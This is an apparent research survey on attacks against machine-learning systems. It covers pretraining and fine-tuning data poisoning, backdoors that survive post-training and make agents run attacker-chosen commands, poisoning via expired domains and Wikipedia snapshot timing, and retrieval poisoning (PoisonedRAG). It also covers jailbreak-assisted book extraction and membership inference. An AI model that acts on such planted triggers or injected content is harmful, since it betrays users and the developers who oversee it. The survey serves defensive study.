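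The standard medical benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models, which surprised the researchers. The attack apparently didn't use a hidden trigger, so a trigger can't explain the failure. The benchmarks may have missed the poisoning because their questions didn't cover what the misinformation had changed.

The team proposed a filter that checks the model's answers instead of its training data. It compares medical claims in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models in near real time. NYU Langone says the filter works with any model and runs on ordinary consumer hardware.

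A filter of this kind doesn't depend on how the error got into the model, so it could also catch mistakes caused by accidentally corrupted data. But it flags only 91.9% of harmful content (its sensitivity), so it misses about one harmful item in twelve. The hospital's account doesn't include how often the filter flags correct answers, which would decide whether doctors keep it switched on. The filter presumably can't judge claims about treatments too new or too rare to be in the graph.

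### Larger models

The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained has 13 billion parameters, and the closest evidence on larger models comes from fine-tuning. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters in three situations: someone deliberately fine-tunes a model on harmful data, a developer fails to clean the data properly, or an attacker contaminates it. Larger models learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of harmful data faster than smaller ones did.

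The preprint of *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that the Gemma-2 models were an exception, with larger versions less susceptible. It also reports that higher poisoning rates generally led to more harmful behaviour. This result does not separate the effect of the percentage of poisoned data from the effect of the number of poisoned examples, because in a dataset of fixed size the two rise together.

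The pretraining evidence on model size is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to context extraction, but saw no clear pattern in their other three attacks. Souly and colleagues found about the same vulnerability from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They argue that their results and Bowen and colleagues' together imply that larger models trained on more data will become increasingly susceptible. That is plausible, but it combines a fine-tuning trend with a pretraining one, and their own attack didn't become visibly easier as model size increased.

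Souly and colleagues also point out that a larger dataset gives attackers more places to plant poisoned documents. If 250 documents remain enough as developers collect more text, poisoning becomes easier.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Souly and colleagues' main pretraining results all come from models at the end of pretraining, before the post-training that turns them into chatbots. The researchers say they haven't demonstrated an attack that persists through realistic post-training.

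The researchers also tested the effect of further training on clean data. They trained Pythia on poisoned data until the German backdoor worked almost every time, then continued for at least 1,700 steps without poison. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but they tried only three mixtures and draw no conclusion about which lasts longest. In a related run, the model at first also responded to phrases that resembled the trigger, and clean training soon corrected this. For a while, more clean training can therefore make a backdoor harder to find by accident without removing it.

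Fine-tuning gave a stronger result. Training on 100,000 clean examples after all the poison reduced the success rate on Llama to almost zero, but the same number had little effect when the poison was scattered among them. The claim that clean data doesn't matter therefore applies only to clean data mixed with the poison. Random mixing is a reasonable assumption for documents in a pretraining set, but post-training always comes after pretraining.

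Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour works faster still. Souly and colleagues simulated safety training by teaching the backdoored models to answer in English even when the question was in German. For GPT-3.5, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 cut it almost to zero. This may overstate how well a developer would do, because the researchers knew which behaviour to train against. They also cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models. But Hubinger's team inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning, so the study doesn't show that backdoors from pretraining would be as persistent.

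The most demanding persistence test so far is from October 2026. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, and poisoned at most 0.1% of the text. They then used only clean data to train each model into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. This later training used sample tasks, preference pairs and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries command-line tasks and is rewarded for success. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

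The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at that company might type in an ordinary request. For the 0.1% rate, the table shows how often the finished agents issued the malicious command. In the "32 tries" columns, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

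| Model size (parameters) | File path, one try | File path, 32 tries | Rare string, one try | Rare string, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the 92.7% because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair for a widely used product, but 50.9% is the better figure for the chance that a particular request goes wrong. These figures are averages of three training runs, which varied a lot. For the middle-sized model and the file path, the results ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% over 32 tries.

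The poison caused the backdoor, since clean models never issued the command and poisoned ones did so in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger. The backdoor had a stronger effect after post-training than before, probably because the model first had to learn the format in which agents receive requests. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore underestimate the effect.

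How the poison was written made a large difference. Zhang and colleagues had used sample conversations that demonstrate the unwanted behaviour. When Hu and colleagues did the same, the largest model's success rate on file paths over 32 tries was only 3.2%. The 92.7% came from ordinary-looking documents that state the rule as a fact. The earlier jailbreak attack may therefore have failed partly because of how its documents were written, although Hu and colleagues didn't test a jailbreak.

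This is good evidence that a harmful backdoor can survive an entire training pipeline, at least in small models. It is weaker evidence on whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the training data, because every model trained on the same amount of text, as in Zhang and colleagues' study. The three pretraining studies are also not fully independent, since Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all of them.

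Hu and colleagues did try smaller amounts, using the rare string and the largest model in a single run each:

- At 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, the attack succeeded on 20.0% of prompts over 32 tries.
- At 0.01%, or about 50,000 documents, it succeeded on 0.8%.
- At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it succeeded on 1.4%.

They attribute the reversal between the last two to chance. With about 1,000 test prompts, the difference is roughly 14 prompts against 8.

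Those 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that made all of Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish. So about the same amount of poison was enough to produce a trivial behaviour measured straight after pretraining, but achieved very little for a complicated one measured in a finished agent. The comparison can't separate the effect of the harder task from that of post-training, and Hu and colleagues didn't try the much stronger file-path trigger at the lower rates. The number of poisoned documents describes the attacker's task better than their percentage of the training data does for a simple backdoor at the end of pretraining. But 250 documents are probably too few to make a finished agent run malicious commands, and the experiments don't yet show how many would be enough.

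## Can attackers reach real training data, and have they?

In the experiments on language models, the researchers put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, but a real attacker has to get another organisation to collect them. News reports often leave out this step. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, writes that attackers need only post 250 poisoned documents online to plant a backdoor in a language model of any size. But the largest models Souly and colleagues pretrained had 13 billion parameters, and their result doesn't show how hard it is to get poison into a real training set, or whether anyone has done it.

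### Buying expired web addresses

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied this missing step in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They examined ten image datasets that are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or a person's name. The publishers don't distribute the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so everyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the publisher compiled the list.

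Someone who buys an expired domain on the list can serve different pictures from the same addresses, but can't change the captions, which are in the published list. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning because the publisher and the later user see different data.

In 2022, researchers looked up every domain hosting images in several datasets, and they later checked what the expired ones would cost. For about $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled roughly 41,000 images, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million captioned images. Older lists are more exposed. Expired domains hosted 6.48% of the images in PubFig, a collection of faces from 2010, compared with 0.71% of those in LAION-400M. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it, because some domains had lapsed while its makers spent nearly a year collecting the addresses.

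Buying expired domains lets an attacker poison a dataset only if people still download it. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each list and logged the requests. Even with a strict rule for what counted as a download, they recorded more than 800 in six months that they could have poisoned. They poisoned none of them, because their server answered every image request with an error message.

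Researchers tested data poisoning on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, all hosted on domains that someone could have bought for $1,000 in total. They then trained a model that matches images with text on the altered data. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time, and it made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsuitable more than 90% of the time.

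This study therefore connects price, access and effect, which most research on poisoning doesn't. However, the 60% figure comes from a test that assumed a budget of $1,000, not $60, because an attacker with a particular target needs pictures with suitable captions, and the cheapest 41,000 have arbitrary ones.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Anyone can add a falsehood to Wikipedia, though volunteers often remove it within minutes. Developers usually train on snapshots, copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. A snapshot preserves each article as it stood when the copying program reached it, including any vandalism that an editor removed a minute later. Carlini and colleagues found that an outsider could predict when an article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker could use that prediction to make a malicious edit shortly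 before the copy, which they call frontrunning.

Without editing anything themselves, Carlini and colleagues estimated from public records of past edits and corrections that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the documents in the English Wikipedia. The figure is the average chance that one well-timed edit survives until the snapshot, not the share of text an attacker could take over, since an edit usually changes only part of an article. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 altered articles in one snapshot would have to make about 3,800 malicious edits. Carlini and colleagues expect Wikipedia's bans and limits on editing to stop anything on the scale of 6.5%.

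The estimate is probably too low for attacks on a few chosen articles, because it rests on cautious assumptions and allows one attempt per article. A real attacker could keep trying or choose pages that few people watch. Editions in other languages are often easier targets, with a median estimate of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%.

The damage also depends on how much of the training data comes from Wikipedia. It supplied over 75% of the words for BERT, an influential early language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, the dataset used in the NYU team's medical experiment.

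### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten image datasets. Six now come with a hash of each image, so a downloader can tell whether the image has changed. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

Hash checks also reject harmless changes, because a hash changes even when a website only resizes a picture. Of the 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 dataset, 1.8 million no longer matched the originals. A developer who uses the check loses well over half of the remaining data, nearly all of it presumably harmless, so some will leave it off. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes when the researchers revised it.

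For Wikipedia, they suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until it could include trusted moderators' corrections. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots. Neither remedy would do much for general web crawls, which supply much of the training data for large language models but have no trusted original to compare with and no moderators.

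### A search for tampering

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anybody had already used the expired domains. After such an attack, both the domain's owner and its images should have changed since the list came out. In Conceptual Captions 3M, the 2018 dataset, one domain with more than ten images met both conditions. Its new owner was a speculator whose server returned an advertisement for every image request. Anyone who downloaded the dataset would have trained on adverts under the old captions, which is an integrity failure but presumably not poisoning, since the owner wanted to make money from visitors.

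By August 2022, 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed. Researchers therefore examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found none that looked malicious.

This is better evidence than a lack of news stories, because the team inspected the data instead of waiting for a model to misbehave. But the evidence covers two datasets and one method of attack, and it does not extend past 2022. The team's experiment needed only 1,000 pictures, and an attacker could have spread that many over small domains outside the sample.

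### False pages that a chatbot retrieves

Much of what the press calls poisoned AI involves no training data. Chatbots that search the web or a document library before answering can repeat a false page that they have just read. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, measured how well this works and state that their attack leaves the training data alone. They pose the attacker's problem roughly as follows:

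> Choose P to maximise the share of target questions Q for which LLM(Q, top k texts from D ∪ P) = R

D is the library, P is the set of planted texts, and R is the answer the attacker wants the model to give to question Q. The "top k texts" are the k texts that the retriever (the search component) scores as most similar to Q. Unlike data poisoning, this attack leaves the model's parameters unchanged and alters only what the model reads.

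A planted text works only if the retriever ranks it among the top k texts and the language model gives the attacker's answer when the text is in its prompt. In one test, Zou and colleagues added five texts per question to a library of about 2.7 million, and the system gave the planted answer to 97% of the questions. The attacker couldn't read the library or send queries to the retriever or the model.

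Five planted texts can matter in a library of 2.7 million because they compete only with the other texts the retriever selects. If it returns five texts, all five can be planted. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. An attacker would probably find it harder to falsify answers about a subject on which the library has many good documents.

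Similar results exist for the open web. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* (2026) describes tests at Cornell Tech of AI agents that search the web and write reports. About 13 planted words were enough to get a fictional product into 38–51% of responses. The researchers altered the text after the agent had retrieved it, so a real comment would succeed less often because the agent might never find it. Koebler's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (2026) reports that peptide sellers have spammed a Reddit forum on biohacking to influence AI search results.

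The distinction matters in the best-known case of 2026. In June, AI-generated answers on the search engine DuckDuckGo reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from his vice-president. The story came from r/PoisonAI, a Reddit forum whose members make up falsehoods for AI systems to absorb. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, blames the campaign but also thinks the AI invented connections between its sources. Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026) quotes the security specialist Teddy Ferdinand, who doesn't consider the claim a hallucination. In his view, the system summarised falsified Reddit posts and a fake local news site without judging their reliability, so the model itself may have worked correctly.

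An operator can often tell whether a falsehood came from a web page or from training by repeating the prompt with search turned off. The falsehood probably came from a page if it disappears, but the model may have learned it if it persists. An operator can block a page in minutes but may have to retrain the model to remove a learned falsehood.

Planted pages can still become training data later. According to Exame, Google agreed to pay Reddit $60 million a year to train its models on the site's conversations. Members of r/PoisonAI have therefore posted their stories on a site where at least one large developer collects data, although nobody has shown that the stories passed its filters.

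### The cases on record

The usual example of poisoning in a live product is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and designed to learn from its conversations. Tay soon posted racist and offensive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users, deleted as many as 96,000 tweets and suspended the experiment. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reports that users obtained some of the messages by asking Tay to repeat what they had written, which a program can do without learning anything. Tay composed other messages itself, and these may reflect what users had taught it, but Microsoft didn't disclose the exact flaw.

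*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a report for an Israeli security institute, includes Tay among four "real-world" cases. Two of the others were experiments rather than attacks, so an incident count taken from this list would be too high. One, on Wikipedia and LAION in 2023, appears to be the work of Carlini and colleagues, who altered neither. The other is a 2018 study of models that set doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

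The less famous attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter may be closer to real poisoning. The security company Vectra AI's *data poisoning* guide cites a report of at least four large-scale attempts between November 2017 and early 2018. Attackers with many accounts could plausibly reach the filter's training data by marking messages as spam or not spam. But reported attempts aren't evidence that the filter changed.

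It is unclear how much the protest movement has affected commercial models. Artists use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures before posting them, so some altered pictures have probably entered training sets. Vectra AI's *data poisoning* guide reports that in experiments with Nightshade, fewer than 100 poisoned samples were enough to control how the image generator Stable Diffusion SDXL responded to a prompt. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that commercial models are considerably harder to poison because companies filter their data first, but it offers no measurements and names no commercial model that has changed.

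Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, targets language models. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead AI companies' crawlers to a stream of code full of errors. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, repeats one anonymous source's claim to the technology site The Register that Poison Fountain's members work for major US AI companies. If it is true, the members may know how those companies filter data. Landymore writes that it is not yet known how many sites will join or whether the companies can simply remove the material.

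The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that publishes propaganda, apparently in part for machines to read. According to ExecutiveGov, researchers at the Atlantic Council found that popular chatbots cite its domains. These citations suggest that the chatbots retrieved the pages. Hershkovitz writes that the network has also placed material in several language editions of Wikipedia, from which developers "may later" scrape it. Crawlers have probably collected some of this material, but that is a guess, and a few propaganda pages in a large crawl would not necessarily change how a model answers questions about the war in Ukraine or anything else.

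Malicious packages on model hubs are the best documented of these cases and have the least to do with training data. Hugging Face is a website where developers share models and datasets. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer reported that a repository there had reached the top of the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. The repository's loading program installed software that steals passwords from Windows computers. JFrog, another security company, counted 495 malicious models on the site in its report on 2025. Attackers can use such packages to infect computers with malware without poisoning a dataset or changing how a model answers, and conventional security tools can look for the malicious code.

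| Case | Did it reach training data? | Did it change a model? | Who established it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Possibly, through users' messages | Offensive output, but learning unproven | Microsoft confirmed an attack, but not how it worked |
| Gmail spam filter | Plausibly | Not shown | A press report that Vectra AI cites |
| Nightshade | Probably, for some pictures | Only in experiments | Researchers, for the experiments |
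| Poison Fountain | Unknown | Not shown | Nobody; the project describes its own aims |
| r/PoisonAI | Not shown | Not shown; a search tool repeated a planted story | Journalists and a security specialist |
| Pravda network | Plausibly | Not shown; chatbots cite its sites | Atlantic Council researchers, for the citations |
| Model-hub malware | No | No evidence of altered answers | HiddenLayer and JFrog, for the malware |

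MITRE's ratings follow a similar pattern, with one apparent exception. In July 2026 it merged its entry for publishing poisoned datasets (AML.T0019) into a wider one for datasets, models and agents' tools (AML.T0115). According to Vectra AI, MITRE rates publishing poisoned models and tools as "realized", the highest of three levels, and publishing poisoned datasets only as "demonstrated". But it also rates training data poisoning itself as "realized". A case like Tay might be enough for that rating if it requires only that somebody tried the technique on a real system. The rating is not proof that an outsider has planted a lasting change in a production model (one that a company offers to users).

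### Why the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence

As of early October 2026, none of these cases is a confirmed example of an attacker changing a production model by poisoning its training data, though Tay comes closest. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Vectra AI's timeline of research and incidents, which runs to May 2026, lists no confirmed one either.

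How much this should reassure anyone depends on how likely a successful attack would be to become public. Let p be the probability, before looking at the record, that at least one such attack has happened, and let d be the probability that the public would know about it by now. If there are no reports, Bayes' rule gives a new probability:

> p′ = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 30%. The absence of publicly known attacks lowers the probability to about 4% if nine in ten attacks would become public, but only to about 28% if one in ten would.

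For availability poisoning, d may be fairly high, because many users would notice a chatbot that had become useless. For a backdoor, it is probably very low. Somebody would have to come across the trigger, recognise the odd answer as more than an ordinary mistake, trace it to particular documents and publish the finding. Outsiders can seldom trace it, because companies that build large models rarely release their training data. Discussing models that discriminate against certain groups, an expert quoted in Fortune (2025) similarly says that people easily notice a model that doesn't respond at all, but not one that is slightly less helpful to them.

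The silence is somewhat stronger evidence about the protesters, because they want publicity. If r/PoisonAI had taught a major model a falsehood, its members would presumably have said so, and the success they are known for is a search result. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a government or criminal group with a working backdoor, since they would lose it by revealing it.

Vectra AI looked for a figure on how often data poisoning happens in several major industry reports, including the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* and Stanford's *2026 AI Index*, and found none. Vectra sells security products, so it would have had an incentive to publish a figure if it had found one.

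Almost all of this evidence concerns the public web. TechRadar suggests that hospitals and banks may be more attractive targets than the big chatbots because their systems often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. That is plausible, but such attacks would also be less likely to reach the news, so the public record is an even poorer guide to them. The hospital's labelling contractor can already write to the training data without buying a domain or timing an edit, so the $60 estimate doesn't apply to the contractor. The hospital would learn more by finding out who checks the labels.

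## What does a data breach do to a machine-learning pipeline?

The hospital's labelling contractor could steal patient records as well as mislabel them. Theft alone does not change the model, but an intruder who can write to the storage can alter files as well as copy them. Data can also leak through the trained model, whose answers may reproduce parts of its training data. These routes need different responses, usually from different people.

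### Theft from storage, contractors and software suppliers

Attackers may steal training data because it describes real people or because it is valuable to a competitor. OWASP's entry on development-time data leaks covers both motives. It also covers test data, and leaks caused by unintended failures rather than theft.

Stolen test data is a partial exception to the rule that theft doesn't affect models. If the test questions become public, later models may train on them and score well by remembering the answers. The test then becomes a less reliable measure of the developer's next model, although the current model is unchanged.

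The breach at Mercor shows that a theft can start far from a model's developer. Mercor is a startup that recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. The code collected login credentials and was gone within hours of its discovery, but it could still spread widely because developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

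It is much less clear what the thieves took. Lapsus$, an extortion gang with an obvious reason to exaggerate, claimed to have Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Nolan reports that the gang claimed up to four terabytes, while The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reports a claim of hundreds of gigabytes. The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Reports that the breach also exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects remain unconfirmed.

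By 23 April 2026, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed contractors' job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor strongly disputes what it calls speculative claims. Meta paused its work with the company while it investigated.

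Much of the data in these allegations describes the people who make training data, and an organisation that inventories only its datasets could easily overlook it. Some of it may also be training data, because the plaintiffs allege that Mercor used recorded interviews to train AI models.

Nothing public suggests that the intruders changed any training data at Mercor. So for a customer such as Meta, the breach is a possible loss of confidentiality at a company whose servers it doesn't run, through a library it may not have known about. OWASP warns that outside software running in the engineering environment can gain access to training data, and it includes supplier management among its general controls for development. But it leaves supplier management out of its list of controls for data leaks, even though it notes in the same entry that thieves can steal data through the supply chain. A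 risk manager who copies only that list would miss the control most relevant to Mercor's customers.

Risks listed separately in a register may also be linked through a shared supplier. Suppose three subsidiaries each face a 10% chance of a breach that would cost $400,000. Their combined expected loss is $120,000 whether or not they use the same labelling contractor. If their breaches are independent, the chance that all three happen is 0.1%. If a breach at one shared contractor would expose all three, the chance is 10%. Adding up the three exposures gives the correct expected loss but doesn't show how likely a $1.2 million loss is.

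### What a model memorises

A language model memorises a passage when it stores details specific to that passage, beyond the general patterns of language that help it predict any text. A model that completes one patient's telephone number has probably memorised a record, whereas one that completes "the capital of France is" has learned something found in thousands of documents.

*How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model can store. The researchers trained models on random strings of bits, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. When they trained models on real text, memorisation grew with the dataset until the capacity was full. After that, the models relied more on general patterns and memorised less of each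 example.

At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could store about 450 megabytes. If it trains on 20 billion tokens, or very roughly 80 gigabytes of text, it has room for well under 1% of the raw text. Even with compression, it can't memorise most of its training text.

That is only an average, and a patient cares about one record. If the hospital fine-tunes a chatbot on its own data, twelve thousand records of a kilobyte each come to 12 megabytes, a small fraction of the model's 450-megabyte capacity. The comparison is rough because pretraining has already used much of that capacity, but a small private dataset that the model is trained on several times is more exposed than an average web page.

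### Getting the text back out

Training-data extraction means recovering training examples by querying a model. It works because a language model writes one token at a time, so the probability that it reproduces a passage of k tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

> P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.99, the model reproduces the whole passage about 61% of the time. At 0.9 per token, this falls to about 0.5%, and at 0.3 it practically never happens. Long exact matches are therefore strong evidence of memorisation. But even at 0.9 per token, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has about a 92% chance of getting at least one exact copy.

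In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could extract books from commercial chatbots. They checked whether a model would continue a passage from a book and, if it did, repeatedly asked for more. They then measured how much of the book they had recovered in long, nearly exact stretches. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguards. They recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 also needed a jailbreak, and it refused to continue after 4.0%.

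These percentages don't rank the companies' safeguards, because the researchers used different settings for each model. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The study still shows that a commercial chatbot's safeguards can fail to stop extraction.

A famous novel is a poor proxy for a patient record. Copies and quotations of Harry Potter appear all over the web, so its sentences may occur many times in training data, while a patient's record may occur once. Ahmed and colleagues could also check the output against the book, but an outsider who gets a plausible address from the hospital's chatbot can't easily tell whether it came from the training data or is fabricated.

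Rare training data can also leak. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) recovered names, telephone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early language model. They showed that text can be extracted even if it appears in only one training document, although that document may repeat it many times.

A reasonable risk register entry for the hospital would therefore describe extraction as a demonstrated technique whose likelihood for its own records is unknown. The hospital could estimate this better by adding invented patients to the fine-tuning data for a separate test copy of the model, which it would not use on real cases, and then trying to extract their records.

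### Working out who was in the data

Membership inference means determining whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker already has the record and learns only that it was used for training, but that can be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a patient's record was in the training set has learned the diagnosis.

The simplest attack measures the model's loss on the record. Models tend to have a lower loss on examples they trained on, but they also have a low loss on any text that is easy to predict, such as a standard consent form. A stronger attack, the likelihood ratio attack, corrects for this. The attacker trains many similar models, some with the record and some without it, and calculates:

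> Λ(x) = p(loss on x if x was in the training data) / p(loss on x if x was not)

Here x is the record, and the loss is the value the attacker observed on the target model. A ratio well above 1 suggests the record was in the training data. The consent form would score close to 1, because its loss is low whether or not the model was trained on it.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applied this attack to language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Earlier attacks on pretrained language models had often done little better than guessing, and it was unclear whether those attacks were poorly designed or membership inference itself was ineffective on such models. The stronger attack had modest success, with an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that the attack gives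 a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

An attacker would rarely do even that well on a large commercial model, because training dozens of comparable models costs far too much. Morris and colleagues also predict that modern language models are trained on too much data for membership inference to be reliable on an average example.

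Unusual records may still stand out, which an average score does not show. Suppose an attack correctly flags 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. Its AUC could be unimpressive, yet a flag multiplies the odds of membership by ten. This raises the probability of membership to about 91% if the attacker initially put it at 50%, but only to about 9% if 1 in 100 candidates is a member. The attack is therefore a serious threat to a patient whom a neighbour already suspects of attending the clinic, but of little use for searching a whole city.

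Attackers can also use extraction and membership inference to strengthen each other. For example, an attacker who has collected a thousand plausible addresses could use membership inference to guess which are real. Stealing the model makes both attacks easier, because the thief can query a private copy without limits or logs. OWASP notes that training data may leak from a stolen model, so a register entry that treats the weights only as intellectual property can understate the harm from losing them.

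### Why deleting the file doesn't stop the leak

After a breach of storage, staff can quickly stop further access by revoking the stolen password, although they can't retrieve the copies already taken. They can't stop a leak through a model this way, because there is no stolen password to revoke.

After training, the model no longer uses the original files. In the earlier example of the mean, deleting the file of readings after training would leave w at about 1.9. Likewise, if the hospital deletes a patient's record, its chatbot's weights stay the same, and so does the probability the chatbot assigns to each token in the patient's address.

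The surest remedy is to retrain without the record. This is straightforward for the small prescription model. For a large language model, it may be prohibitively expensive if the record entered during pretraining, but manageable if it entered during fine-tuning and the developer still has the weights from before fine-tuning. Unlearning may avoid full retraining, but the developer then has to show that the record no longer influences the model. Checking that an address doesn't appear in a few hundred answers isn't enough, because a short test could easily miss a passage that appears once in 200 attempts.

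An output filter can block a known address in the meantime, but the address stays in the weights, and the filter may miss a translation or a version with different spacing. The filter also doesn't cover copies of the model elsewhere. If the hospital has published the weights or given them to a partner, it can't make everyone replace them.

The record is easier to remove if the chatbot looks records up in a library when it answers, though this often gives it access to sensitive documents. Deleting the record from the library, along with any cached copies, prevents the chatbot from retrieving it again. A hospital that expects patients to ask for deletion therefore has a reason to keep personal details out of training and supply them only when the chatbot is queried. It can also limit how much a model retains from any one record by training it with differential privacy, which adds calibrated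 noise but reduces accuracy.

### When the intruder can write as well as read

In the best documented case of a breach that allowed tampering, Microsoft's AI researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with a download link. The link included an access token, a string that grants rights to a storage account in Microsoft's cloud. The token should have let people read only the models, but it covered the entire account, according to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, a report by Wiz, the security company that found the problem.

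The account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. According to Microsoft (2023), the incident exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

The headline figure of 38 terabytes measures only the loss of confidentiality, and the private files that Wiz and Microsoft describe were mostly ordinary office data. The danger specific to machine learning came from the token's permissions. Wiz confirms that the token gave "full control", so anyone with the link could delete and overwrite files as well as read them. The same account held the models that Microsoft was inviting people to download. Opening a file in their format can run code, and an intruder could have added malicious code to every model. An intruder could presumably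 also have replaced the weights with a backdoored version, which a search for malicious code wouldn't catch.

The researchers first published a token in July 2020, and in October 2021 they extended its expiry date to 2051. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft revoked the token two days later. Microsoft acknowledges that its own scanner had detected the link earlier, but that the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm.

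Neither company reports that anyone altered a model. Microsoft calls the token "overly-permissive" but doesn't otherwise mention the write permission or say whether it checked the model files. It concludes that the exposure put no customers at risk, but a researcher who had downloaded one of the models might want more detail. Such checks can be difficult. Wiz points out that the cloud service recorded the use of these tokens only if the account's owner had turned on logging, at extra cost. Without logs, Microsoft would have needed trustworthy copies of the files to compare with those in storage.

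Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion at the model-sharing site, with unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by the company's services. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, public datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site), and it checked its published software packages and found them clean. Its statement about tampering doesn't cover the internal datasets that the intruder accessed.

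Later findings added to the list of what the intruder reached. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), a summary on a personal blog, lists five customer datasets, internal credentials, one database and some code repositories. The datasets appeared to relate to benchmarks, so the concern about leaked test questions may apply. Hugging Face found no bulk copying of the database and no changes to it from the machines it examined. These findings are limited, as Dubach cautions, because finding no changes doesn't show that the intruder lacked permission to make them.

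Based on public evidence, the Hugging Face case is a confirmed breach of confidentiality with no known alteration of datasets or models. It would be wrong to record it as a poisoning incident, though it is too early to rule out tampering.

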